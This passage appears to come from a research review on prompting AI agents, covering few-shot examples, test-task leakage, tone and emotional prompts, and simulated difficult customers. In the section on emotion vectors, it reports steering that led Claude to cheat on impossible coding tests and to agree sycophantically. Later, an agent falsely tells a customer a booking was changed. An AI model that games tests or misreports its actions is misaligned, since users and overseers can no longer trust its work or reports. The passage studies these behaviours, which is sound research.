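| Model | Both match | One matches | One of each kind | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 32.0% | 1.6% |
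| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 17.9% | Prompt too long | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 16.6% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 6.6% |

With no matching example, every model's success rate fell to single digits. This may be partly because agents with a heating task received examples of putting objects away, and so may never have seen the command for heating. But two further tests with GPT-3.5 Instruct suggest that this is not the whole explanation. When the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task involved two, success fell from 52% to 9%, although the agent only had to do the same thing twice. When the examples showed heating, success on simple putting tasks fell from 18% to zero, even though heating tasks also include picking up an object and putting it somewhere.

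ReAct's gains in this game therefore seem to come largely from having a very similar example to follow. Verma and colleagues call this approximate retrieval, in which the model finds the closest pattern in its prompt and adapts it. Even with the thoughts moved to the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 46.6% to 10.4% without a matching example.

The middle columns are more encouraging for developers, who usually don't know what the next customer will ask for. One matching example was enough for two of the four models. A set of examples covering every kind of task worked about as well as two matching examples for the three models that could fit it in. However, the researchers always put the matching example last, which had worked best for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A live agent could do the same only if its software first recognised the type of request.

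These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their low scores partly reflect the set-up. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 Instruct, perhaps because the prompt's format suits text-completion models better than chat models. Newer models' scores may therefore not collapse to the same extent. In the hidden-grid experiments by Matsutani and colleagues, newer models did benefit from examples with a different layout, but the question stayed the same, so the experiments don't show how well those models would do with examples of a different kind of question.

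### Copying the wrong details

Even an example of the right kind can mislead an agent if its wording differs from the task's. Verma and colleagues replaced 36 names in the examples with rough synonyms, so that "cabinet" became "cupboard" and "fridge" became "refrigerator", but kept the original names in the game. GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate fell from 27.6% to 1.6%. GPT-4 solved eight tasks instead of 14, Claude 3 Opus solved 30 instead of 34, and GPT-3.5 Instruct did slightly better. Agents probably fail because they copy "go to cupboard 1" from the example in a house that has only cabinets. The same could happen to an airline's agent if the airline renames a tool or a fare class but leaves the old name in the examples.

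Other irrelevant details did less harm. When the examples had a different destination from the task and included pointless repeated actions, the OpenAI models' scores changed by at most 2.4 points, though Claude 3 Opus's score fell by ten. The models could evidently replace one destination with another more easily than adjust the sequence of steps.

Tidying up an example can also remove useful information. In one version, the agent in the examples went straight to the right place every time, without searching. GPT-4 improved from 23.3% to 50%, but the other three models lost between 5 and 13 points, perhaps because the examples no longer showed how to search. Similarly, an airline example in which the first flight search finds a free seat doesn't show what the agent should do when the flight is full.

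### Test tasks among the examples

If agents do best with examples that closely resemble the task, they should do better still when the example *is* the task. The few-shot agent that the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard later withdrew had accidentally been given such examples. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report that they spent about $1,000 testing this agent with several models before they found the error. They had taken the agent from τ-bench's official code, which loads its example runs from a file. When they searched the agent's logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find specified behaviour, they discovered that the file contained tasks from the test.

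The researchers excluded the agent from their October 2025 paper. They call the scores meaningless but do not estimate how much the leak raised them. Comparing the few-shot agent with a different agent wouldn't provide an estimate, because scores also depend heavily on the rest of an agent's software. On the current *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort scores 56% in a simple tool-calling agent and 18% in a general-purpose one, with one run of each. A fair estimate would require rerunning the same few-shot agent with clean examples.

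Even with the leak, the agent made mistakes, and Kapoor and colleagues list several costly ones from its logs. With GPT-5, it failed to charge a customer $50 for an extra bag, and with Claude Opus 4.1, it charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. If an agent still fails often enough despite a leak, its average score looks like that of an ordinary, decent agent and alone gives little reason for suspicion.

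Leakage is especially misleading in tests of reliability. Suppose an agent has a 0.4 chance of success on each of 50 tasks. Someone then puts ten of them in its examples, and the agent solves those ten every time by repeating the recorded tool calls. Casually worded requests lower its chance of success to 0.3 on the other 40 tasks but make no difference to the leaked ones.

| | No leak | Ten tasks leaked |
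|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| pass^5 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The average rises by less than a third, but pass^5 becomes about twenty times as high. The agent looks far more consistent and somewhat more robust, although it is no better at any request outside the file. Repeating the test more often doesn't expose the problem, since an agent that copies a solution will copy it again. To find it, developers need to check the examples against the test tasks for near-duplicates as well as exact matches.

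Even with the examples removed, a model may have access to the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which are trained only to predict text, were given a few solved test questions and wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Those questions weren't in the prompt, so the models had probably seen the test in training. Agents with web access can also look up the answers. Scale Labs calls this search-time contamination and found that search agents' sources included the dataset site Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the answer to its task on Hugging Face or in a paper online, although in some of them the agent didn't use it.

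### Agents that collect their own examples

Similarity can also help an agent legitimately if the agent looks up the closest matches to each new task in a large store of past runs. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian built such an agent with GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025). It started with a few human-written examples, attempted a set of training tasks and stored every successful run. At each step of a new task, it searched the store for the six or ten most similar pieces of earlier runs and added them to its prompt.

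The researchers tested the agent in AlfWorld, InterCode-SQL (answering questions by querying a database) and Wordcraft (combining elements to make new ones). The figures are average success rates over five separate trials.

| Contents of the store | AlfWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Those and all successful runs | 89% | 79% | 64% |
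| The same, after two kinds of selection | 93% | 82% | 69% |

On AlfWorld, the stored runs helped about as much as switching to the larger GPT-4o. The agent scored 89% after attempting 3,500 training tasks, while GPT-4o scored 88% with the human-written examples. The agent had already reached 84% after 100 training tasks. On all three tests, most of the improvement came from the first quarter of the training tasks.

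The agent had not attempted the test tasks before, but they came from the same pool as the training tasks. The store held thousands of attempts at six kinds of household chore, so it probably included a close match for almost any test task. These results therefore fit well with those of Verma and colleagues. Searching a large store saves a developer from choosing a similar example by hand, but the results don't show that examples help with an unfamiliar kind of task.

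Sarukkai and colleagues did not report pass^k, but their results hint at how consistent the agent was. They calculated pass@k for the original agent, which had only the human-written examples. The table compares that agent's scores for one and five attempts with the highest single-attempt score for any version of the store.

| Test | Original agent, one attempt | Original agent, best of five | Best agent with stored runs, one attempt |
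|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 73% | 96% | 93% |
| InterCode-SQL | 75% | 82% | 82% |
| Wordcraft | 55% | 72% | 72% |

The original agent could solve nearly all the AlfWorld tasks some of the time. But when it failed a database question once, it usually failed it five times in a row, and stored runs helped less there. In all three tests, the agent with stored runs did no better on one attempt than the original agent did with five. This suggests that the agent's own past successes mostly helped it do regularly what it could already do occasionally, which is what an operator would want. The averages can't prove this, though, because the two agents may have solved different tasks.

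### Successful runs that make bad examples

A run can succeed despite poor decisions, and an agent that retrieves it may repeat those decisions where they do more damage. Sarukkai and colleagues found that some successful runs led to failures when the agent used them as examples. They therefore gave each stored run $\tau$ a score based on what happened after the agent retrieved it:

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i\, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}$$

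Here $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times the agent retrieved the run during task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that task succeeded and 0 if it failed. For example, a run retrieved six times during a successful task and twice during a failed one scores 0.75. For each training task, the researchers kept only the successful run with the highest score. On AlfWorld and Wordcraft, a store of these runs worked better at every size than a store of the lowest-scoring successful runs. On the database questions, the difference appeared only in smaller stores.

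Chance also affected the quality of the stores. It varied noticeably among five agents that attempted the same training tasks, because an early success influences how an agent solves later tasks, and those solutions then enter the store too. As a second kind of selection, the researchers grew five stores in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with a copy of the best. A developer who builds only one store could get a poor one without noticing.

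A simple statistical model could also use the stored runs to predict whether the agent would succeed at a new task, based on the task's goal and first observation. Given one task that the agent solved and one that it failed, the model ranked the solved task higher 77% of the time for database questions and 71% for Wordcraft. An operator could use these predictions to pass the riskiest requests to a person.

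In these tests, the agent finds out at the end of a game or database exercise whether it succeeded, but an airline usually gets no such result for a customer service conversation. If it stored every conversation that ended with a happy customer, it would probably store some in which the agent gave out a certificate against policy. The airline could also leak test tasks into the store if it kept adding runs while testing the agent on a fixed set of tasks.

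### Examples of a single tool call

An example can also be a single tool call instead of a full run. In *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, Anthropic presented a way to attach sample calls to a tool's definition. The definition lists the tool's parameters and their types but often doesn't specify conventions, such as whether to write a date as 2024-05-16 or 16 May 2024. Anthropic's documentation recommends sample calls for tools with nested data, optional parameters or inputs that need a particular format.

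A booking tool, for instance, might take the total number of bags and the number the customer pays for. A sample call with three bags, one of them paid, shows that the total includes the paid bag. That convention holds for every customer, so the example can help with requests unlike it. But the agent can't learn from the example how many free bags a silver member gets, because that depends on the airline's policy.

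Anthropic reported that sample calls raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90% in its internal tests. It did not describe the tasks, so it is unclear how different they were from the examples, and it gave no results for repeated runs. A successful conversation also requires more than correct parameters. Still, Yao and colleagues found that wrong details in tool calls or messages were the largest group of failures in the GPT-4o shop runs they examined, so this kind of improvement could matter.

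Sample calls are also easier to keep up to date than recorded runs. Each one must fit the tool's formal definition, so if a developer renames a parameter, an automatic check can find the outdated examples. In a recorded run, the old name could go unnoticed, and the agent might copy it. Neither kind of example replaces a clear explanation of the tool. Anthropic's 2024 guide *Tool use (function calling)* advised developers to prioritize detailed descriptions over examples and to write at least three or four sentences about each tool, covering what it does, when to use it and what each parameter means.

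## Does the tone of a prompt change how well a model performs?

Many people add sentences like "My job depends on this" to their prompts. Unlike a sample tool call, which can show an agent how to count a customer's bags, these sentences contain no information about the task. By 2023, some users were promising chatbots tips or threatening them with death. Again, most of the evidence on whether this works comes from questions with one right answer.

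### Emotional appeals and insults

Li, Wang and colleagues introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds one of 11 sentences to the end of a prompt, in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023). One is "This is very important to my career", and others tell the model to take pride in its work or stay determined. They tested six models and reported relative gains of 8% on 24 fairly simple tasks called Instruction Induction and 115% on 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection.

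Both figures depend on picking the best of the 11 sentences separately for each task. The table shows average scores with prompts written by people.

| Test | Original prompt | Average of the 11 sentences | Best sentence for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, five examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, no examples | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

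A developer who has to choose a sentence in advance should expect results like those in the middle column. GPT-4's score in the first test fell slightly on average, from 80.75 to 78.96. The scores in the last column would probably be higher than the original prompt's even if all 11 sentences were emotionally neutral, since any change of wording shifts scores a little and that column shows the best of 11 results.

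The 115% is the average of two very different gains. The best sentences raised the BIG-Bench score of the human-written prompts by 17%. They also tripled the score of the program-written prompts, which had barely worked before, from 2.39 to 7.47 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a human expert.

Some of the sentences also change the task. The one that did best on BIG-Bench asks for a confidence score and the main reasons for the answer, which is closer to chain-of-thought prompting than to an emotional appeal. The career sentence did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench.

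Li and colleagues also had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to 30 questions, and the ratings for quality, truthfulness and responsibility rose by an average of 10.9%. But a higher truthfulness score doesn't always mean more useful answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the emotional sentences raised the average truthfulness of the small model Vicuna from 0.77 to 0.82. The share of its answers that contained useful information fell from 0.32 to 0.05, apparently because Vicuna avoided false statements by saying very little.

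In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) also tested rudeness. They wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese and asked native speakers to rank them. On 5,700 English questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Llama 2 70B scored between 49% and 55% at the seven politer levels. At the rudest level, where the prompt called the model a scumbag, it scored 28%, barely better than guessing. GPT-3.5 scored about five points lower at the rudest level than at the second-rudest. GPT-4 scored 76.5% with the rudest prompt and 75.8% with the politest.

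Yin and colleagues point out that models sometimes refuse to respond to insults. A refusal would count as a wrong answer, so Llama's sharp drop in score may have little to do with its ability to solve the questions. Politeness also doesn't easily explain GPT-4's results. Its lowest score, 73.9%, came at the third-rudest level and its highest, 79.1%, at the fourth-rudest. A five-point difference between neighbouring levels looks more like an effect of the prompts' particular wording.

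### A ranking that did not repeat

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that GPT-4o's accuracy rose steadily as prompts went from very polite to very rude. They used ChatGPT to write 50 multiple-choice questions, put each into five tones, and ran GPT-4o ten times with each tone. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The model had to reply with a single letter.

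In February 2026 they ran the same 50 questions again for a follow-up, Dobariya and Kumar (2026), also called *Mind Your Tone*. GPT-4o's average accuracy in the two tests was:

| | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 80.8% | 81.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| Repeat | 82.2% | 81.8% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 82.6% |

The very polite prompts moved from last place to second, and the neutral ones from third to last. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, but the scores were close enough that the ranking could have changed anyway. The first and last tones in the original test were four points apart, which is two questions on a 50-question test.

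The 2025 paper nevertheless reports statistically significant differences for eight of the ten pairs of tones. Those tests compared ten runs of the same 50 questions. They are evidence that GPT-4o would score similarly if it answered those questions again under the same conditions, but not that rude prompts would improve its scores on other questions. Running the same questions more times wouldn't provide that evidence.

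A rough calculation shows how easily 50 questions can produce a winner. Suppose tone has no effect of its own, but any change of wording flips a few borderline answers at random. If two versions of the test typically differ on $d$ questions, the gap between the best and the worst of five versions will be, on average, about

$$2.33 \times \sqrt{d/2} \ \text{ questions}$$

With $d = 2$, that is 2.33 questions, or nearly five points. So a four-point gap is about what five equally good prompts would produce if each pair differed on only two questions.

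Making many comparisons adds to the problem. A test at the usual 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a difference where none exists. Across ten independent tests, the chance of at least one such false result is 40%. The follow-up used seven tones and four models, which allows 84 comparisons between pairs of tones. About four of these could look significant by chance if left uncorrected, though Dobariya and Kumar did correct their main comparisons.

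Studies also test each tone with only a few sentences. If a researcher compares one polite sentence with one rude one, the result may not hold for other polite and rude sentences, even if the comparison uses thousands of questions.

### The same questions with new sentences

The follow-up also used 570 MMLU questions and added two tones, flattery and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*. This time they wrote new sentences of similar length for all seven tones and told the models to reason step by step.

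| Model | Best, May | Worst, May | Best, July | Worst, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Neutral, 81.33% | Threatening, 79.28% | Rude, 89.04% | Neutral, 87.84% |
| GPT-5-nano | Neutral, 82.37% | Threatening, 71.25% | Very rude, 86.98% | Polite, 86.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Threatening, 90.74% | Neutral, 89.42% | Neutral, 90.12% | Rude, 87.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Polite, 72.98% | Flattering, 60.53% | Neutral, 88.25% | Rude, 85.26% |

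No model had the same best or worst tone in both tests. Neutral wording went from best to worst for GPT-4o and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash Lite's results conflicted even within the May paper, where it scored eight points higher with very rude prompts than with neutral ones on the 50 questions but four points lower on the 570.

Chance can't explain all of the gaps in the May test. GPT-5-nano got about 63 fewer questions right when threatened than with neutral wording, and the difference held up across ten runs. But in July it scored slightly better when threatened. The threat that lowered its score in May might have triggered refusals, or the instruction to reason might have kept the model on task in July, but the two tests differ in too many ways to tell.

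Three of the four models scored higher with their worst tone in July than with their best tone in May, Flash Lite by more than 12 points. The instruction to reason is the most likely cause, and if so, it mattered far more than the tone.

### Broader tests find small effects

A test with more questions and fewer tones should be less likely to make one tone look best by chance. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared only neutral, very polite and very rude prompts, using 1,446 questions in six subjects. They ran each version ten times on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They also compared the tones question by question, which accounts for the possibility that other questions might have given a different result.

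Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in five, usually by one or two points. Only four of all 54 comparisons between tones were statistically significant, none of them for Gemini. We would expect about three by chance, and Cai and colleagues did not correct for that. In one of the four, very polite wording lowered GPT-4o mini's philosophy score by 2.1 points compared with neutral wording.

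Cai and colleagues conclude that the effects mostly fade when they combine the subjects into science and humanities. But three of the 18 combined comparisons are significant, a larger share than when the subjects were tested separately. Llama scored 1.9 points higher in the humanities with neutral prompts than with very rude ones, and GPT-4o mini scored 1.4 points higher in science with very polite prompts than with very rude ones. These numbers need some caution because a few of the published error ranges don't match the reported differences. Still, it seems plausible that very rude prompts lower some models' scores by one or two points.

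Tone can also affect performance on individual questions even when its average effect is near zero. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 1* that politeness sometimes improved performance and sometimes lowered it, and that it was hard to predict which it would do on a given question.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested emotion instead of politeness. They put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before each question, for example "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" Across six tests and three models, most scores hardly changed. Strengthening the emotion, from "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry", made little difference on medical questions, and sentences written by human volunteers had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. Scores varied most on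 SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions, but an emotion that raised one model's score there could lower another's.

On GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, Zhao and colleagues also compared adding an emotional sentence with paraphrasing the question. Wherever they put the sentence, accuracy stayed within two points of the original for all four models in this test. Paraphrasing lowered it by 1.3 to 7.8 points. Some paraphrases may have made the problem harder to understand, but the result fits the sensitivity to casual rewording that Rabanser and colleagues measured in agents.

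Zhao and colleagues then trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question. On five tests, this matched or beat the average result from using one fixed emotion, and they conclude that emotion carries a weak signal that a system can use. But a network that chose among six neutral sentences might do just as well, so showing that the emotion matters would require comparing the two networks.

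### Politeness in three languages

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) studied politeness using 22,500 responses from five models to prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. The prompts, published as a collection called PLUM, come in five styles: friendly, deferential, blunt and challenging, condescending, and a plain command. Programs scored each response on eight qualities, including grammar, coherence, readability and the absence of toxic language. Accuracy was not one of them, so a fluent wrong answer could score well.

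Averaging the published scores over the five models gives a different favourite in each language:

| Language | Friendly | Deferential | Challenging | Condescending | Plain command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.595 | 0.598 | 0.599 | 0.609 | 0.628 |
| Hindi | 0.511 | 0.547 | 0.517 | 0.503 | 0.530 |
| Spanish | 0.503 | 0.522 | 0.589 | 0.552 | 0.544 |

Mehta and colleagues attribute this to culture, since Hindi speakers often make requests indirectly and Spanish speakers may accept more directness. That is possible, but each language had its own prompts, so the annotators' wording may also explain the difference. In Spanish, at least, all five models scored highest on the challenging prompts.

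According to the paper's summary, polite prompts improve responses by up to 11%, but friendly prompts came last in the English averages. The 11% figure seems to come from a separate comparison of the effects of a polite or rude earlier conversation. In English, Llama 3 scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one, a difference of about 11%.

### Possible causes of tone effects

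Even carefully matched prompts can contain different instructions. Kumar and Dobariya kept all their sentences between 18 and 25 words, but the rude one told the model to answer immediately with no extra text, the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully, and the neutral one asked for a single letter. A difference in performance between these prompts could come from the requests for speed or care rather than the tone.

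Tone changed the length of responses much more, and more consistently across runs, than it changed accuracy. GPT-4o wrote an average of 223 tokens after the rude sentence and 291 after the flattering one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 1,222 after the neutral sentence and 2,195 after the polite one, so a developer would pay about 80% more for output.

They also allow a test of the popular explanation that a forceful prompt makes the model work harder. Dobariya and Kumar proposed in May that a threat might switch a model into a more thorough mode of reasoning, and that flattery might make it favor agreement over accuracy. They called this a conjecture, supported only by early measurements in which Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones.

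The July results don't support the idea very well. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 18% more with a threat than with neutral wording, but was less accurate (88.6% against 90.1%). GPT-4o was most accurate with the rude sentence, which produced its shortest responses. Flash Lite's neutral responses were both the shortest and the most accurate. But the researchers had turned off the Gemini models' separate hidden reasoning, so a threat might still affect how much the models reason when it is turned on.

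Sometimes a shorter response leaves out a necessary step. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that Flash Lite got wrong with the rude sentence and right with the neutral one. In about 20 of these, it had taken a shortcut to a plausible wrong answer. On a physics question about a launch from a moving truck, the model with the rude sentence applied the standard 45-degree rule in 435 tokens and ignored the truck's speed. With the neutral sentence, it worked through the full calculation in 10,358 tokens and got the right answer. But the model got only 17 more questions right overall with the neutral sentence, so there must have been about eight others that it got right only with the rude one.

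Another explanation is that models have learned from human text what kinds of replies usually follow each tone. Yin and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results on news summaries, which generally got shorter as the English prompts became less polite. With extremely rude prompts, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote longer summaries again. They argue that polite, formal language often appears in detailed instructions, while insults often appear in long arguments. The quality scores stayed about the same. Yin and colleagues measured the change in length, but the link to the training data is their interpretation.

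To explain EmotionPrompt's gains, Li and colleagues calculated how much each word in the prompt influenced the output of one model, Flan-T5-Large. Words such as "success" and "confidence" had a large share of the influence. This shows that the added emotional sentences affected the output, but not that they improved it. On Instruction Induction without examples, Flan-T5-Large scored lower on average with the emotional sentences (22.93) than without them (25.25).

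### Representations of emotion inside a model

Researchers at Anthropic have found internal representations of emotions that do change a model's behaviour. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation. They recorded the model's internal activity on each story, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions:

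$$v_{\text{desperate}} = \bar{a}_{\text{desperate}} - \bar{a}_{\text{all}}$$

The result is a direction in the model's activity, which the researchers call an emotion vector. They also removed patterns common in neutral text.

These vectors respond to the meaning of a prompt, including its emotional content. When a user wrote about losing a job and receiving an eviction notice, the "desperate" vector became active before the model began its reply, although the message didn't contain the word. Changing only the number of milligrams in a message about taking a painkiller also changed the vectors' activity.

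To test whether these vectors affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model, meaning they added or subtracted a vector while it worked. They measured the strength of the steering relative to the usual size of the model's internal activity. They used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem.

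| Emotion vector | Cheating at −0.1 | Cheating at +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | about 65% | about 10% |

One task required a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python normally can. Without steering, the model cheated in 30% of runs. With desperation added at half the maximum strength in the table, it cheated every time, and with the same amount subtracted, it never did. In one steered run, it noticed that the test lists contained evenly spaced numbers, so it wrote code that checked ten entries and used a formula for the total. That code would give wrong results for many other lists without raising an error. Nothing in the model's written reasoning for that run sounded desperate.

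Because the researchers changed the activity directly, their results are much better evidence of cause and effect than a difference between two prompts. But they don't show that a desperate-sounding prompt has the same effect. Steering may push the activity further than a sentence in a prompt would, and these tests measured cheating, not accuracy on questions the model can solve. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that the vectors don't imply the model feels anything.

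Steering towards pleasant emotions also caused problems. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, and subtracting any of these vectors made it harsher. With the "loving" vector added, the model encouraged a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. If a soothing system prompt worked the same way, an airline's agent might cheat less but give in more easily to a customer who demands an undeserved refund.

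Even without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model kept failing one set of tests, and less active once the model passed them by cheating. The task itself can therefore put an agent under this kind of pressure, even when the developer writes a calm prompt.

### Little evidence from agents

Anthropic's programming tasks come closest to agent work, since the model writes code, runs the tests and tries again. But the researchers varied the model's internal activity rather than the tone of its instructions. None of the tone experiments described here tested an agent that calls tools and follows a policy over many steps, so there is very little evidence on whether adding "Please be extremely careful" to a prompt helps an airline's agent.

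The conversations in the study by Mehta and colleagues offer slight evidence that tone affects performance. In English, all five models scored higher after a polite conversation than after a rude one. In Hindi, only three did, and in Spanish only two. One of the eight measures was how closely a response resembled the earlier questions, which is a poor guide to whether an agent would book the right flight. The conversations also varied the user's tone, and an angry customer may disrupt an agent for other reasons, such as leaving out details.

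Tone could matter less for an agent than for a model answering an exam question, because one sentence is a much smaller part of a prompt that also contains pages of policy. But an agent makes many decisions in a row, so a slight change in its behavior could have a larger effect by the end. If a curt prompt shortens the agent's messages, the agent might leave out a rule the customer needs to know, as GPT-4o did with the garden hose order.

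A developer who wants to test this should try several polite and several harsh wordings, since one of each can't separate tone from word choice. All of them should make the same request. If the harsh version includes "answer immediately" and the polite one includes "check carefully", the developer has tested two different instructions. An agent that should check the booking time before it cancels a ticket probably needs an instruction to do so, whatever the tone.

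## How much do impatient, angry or confused users disrupt agents?

A passenger's anger might affect an agent directly, for example by leading it to apologise instead of looking up the booking. The passenger might also be too annoyed to give the booking number, which the agent needs. A mood-aware prompt addresses the anger, but a missing number calls for another question or a database lookup, however the passenger feels. To judge how much such a prompt could achieve, researchers need to vary the customer's mood separately from the information the customer supplies, but most tests of difficult customers change both at once.

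### Adding a trait to a simulated customer

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces τ-Trait, a version of τ-bench in which the simulated customers are impatient, confused, sceptical or incoherent. It keeps τ-bench's airline and retail settings and adds 35 tasks in telecom and telehealth.

A developer can simply tell the model that plays the customer to be impatient, but the effect wears off. When people compared the start and end of ten-turn conversations, they found that the trait had faded in 94.3% of those with prompted customers. He and colleagues therefore steered the customer model, Llama 3.1 8B, much as Anthropic's researchers steered Claude with emotion vectors. The agent under test stays as it is. Each trait vector comes from four pairs of replies to the same messages, with one reply in each pair showing the trait and the other not. The vector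 is the average difference in the model's activity between the two, and a multiple of it is added while the model writes the customer's messages:

$$v = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{trait}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{normal}}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the average activity on a reply, $h$ is the activity during the conversation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the trait. With this method, the trait faded in only 22.9% of conversations and grew stronger in 52.4%, so these customers tend to become more difficult as the conversation goes on.

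The published pairs show that the vectors capture more than the intended mood. In one pair for scepticism, the normal customer reports an account balance of 100, while the sceptic asks whether checking the balance is necessary. In another, only the normal customer passes on a promo code. A vector built from such pairs probably makes the customer withhold information as well as sound doubtful. The pairs for confusion include an angry complaint about a slow refund and a customer who suspects a scam, so the "confused" customers may also be angry and distrustful.

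### How far success fell

The table shows the change in each agent's success rate as a percentage of its original value. For instance, a fall from 60% to 45% would appear as −25.

| Agent | Airline, all traits | Telecom and telehealth, all traits | Shop, all traits | Shop, sceptical | Shop, confused | Shop, impatient | Shop, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | −13.2 | −5.5 | −2.1 | +0.2 | −5.4 | −2.6 | −0.5 |
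| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −12.8 | −28.1 | −29.2 | −34.2 | −25.9 | −22.9 |
| Kimi K2 | −8.7 | −12.2 | −30.0 | −21.9 | −45.7 | −31.2 | −21.4 |
| GPT-5 | −20.4 | −19.9 | −39.6 | −23.3 | −44.1 | −62.6 | −28.3 |

With the same kinds of customers in the shop, GPT-5 lost about 40% of its successes and GLM-4.5 lost about 2%. No trait did the most harm in every setting. Impatience hurt GPT-5 the most in the shop but the least in telecom and telehealth, where the model lost 11.5%. The table shows only relative changes, so GPT-5 might still solve more tasks than GLM-4.5 with difficult customers.

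He and colleagues report an average loss of 4–20% in their abstract and a maximum of 46% in the text. Neither figure fits the table, where GPT-5 loses nearly 40% on average in the shop and 62.6% with impatient customers there. The 46% matches Kimi K2's result with confused shop customers, so it may date from before they added GPT-5.

He and colleagues averaged three runs of each task but published no error ranges for these results. In their check on the customer model, Llama replaced GPT-4o as the customer, with no added traits in either case. GPT-4o's success as the agent fell from 60.4% to 55.0% in the shop and rose from 44% to 55% in telecom. So a loss of 5% or 10% in the table could easily come from chance or from the choice of customer model. GPT-5's losses in the shop are harder to explain this way.

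The steered model also rewrote the requests in 200 multi-turn tasks from the tool-calling test BFCL. GPT-4o lost 41% to 68% of its successes, depending on the trait, and Kimi K2 lost 48% to 80%. Impatience did the least harm to both. These requests follow a script, so if the rewriting blurred a detail, the agent couldn't recover it by asking. That may explain why the losses were much larger than in live conversations.

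### How one conversation failed

He et al. publish two conversations about the same airline task, with Kimi K2 as the agent. The customer, Omar Davis, has money trouble and wants to downgrade all his business-class bookings to economy and find out how much he will save. With the ordinary simulated customer, the agent found that five of his six bookings were in business class, asked for confirmation and downgraded all five.

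With the sceptical customer, the conversation went differently:

1. Davis asks why he should bother giving any details, and says he wants his flights changed to economy.
2. The agent asks for his user ID and reservation ID, and offers to help him "upgrade to economy class".
3. Davis points out the mistake. He gives his user ID but balks at listing his reservations.
4. The agent eventually calls the tool that updates a reservation, for a single booking, with the cabin set to "business".
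5. It tells him that the booking has changed from business to economy and that he has saved $6,594. He ends the conversation.

The agent left four bookings untouched and reported a change that its tool call had not requested. He et al. blame a lack of persistence, since this customer would have given more details if the agent had kept asking. But the agent may not have needed to ask again, because in the successful conversation it looked up the customer's details with the user ID alone. The missing reservation numbers also can't explain why the agent entered the wrong cabin.

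The original τ-bench instruction already describes Davis as "emotional and a bit angry", though willing to cooperate. In the ordinary simulation, he still thanked the agent for being really helpful. The two versions of Davis therefore differ in how readily he cooperates and how angry he sounds.

### Anger, impatience and vagueness compared

Changing one characteristic at a time can separate these effects. *ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) varied whether simulated customers of a home-goods shop were calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. GPT-4o was the agent, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max played the customers.

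| Mood | Patience | Messages | Average success | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
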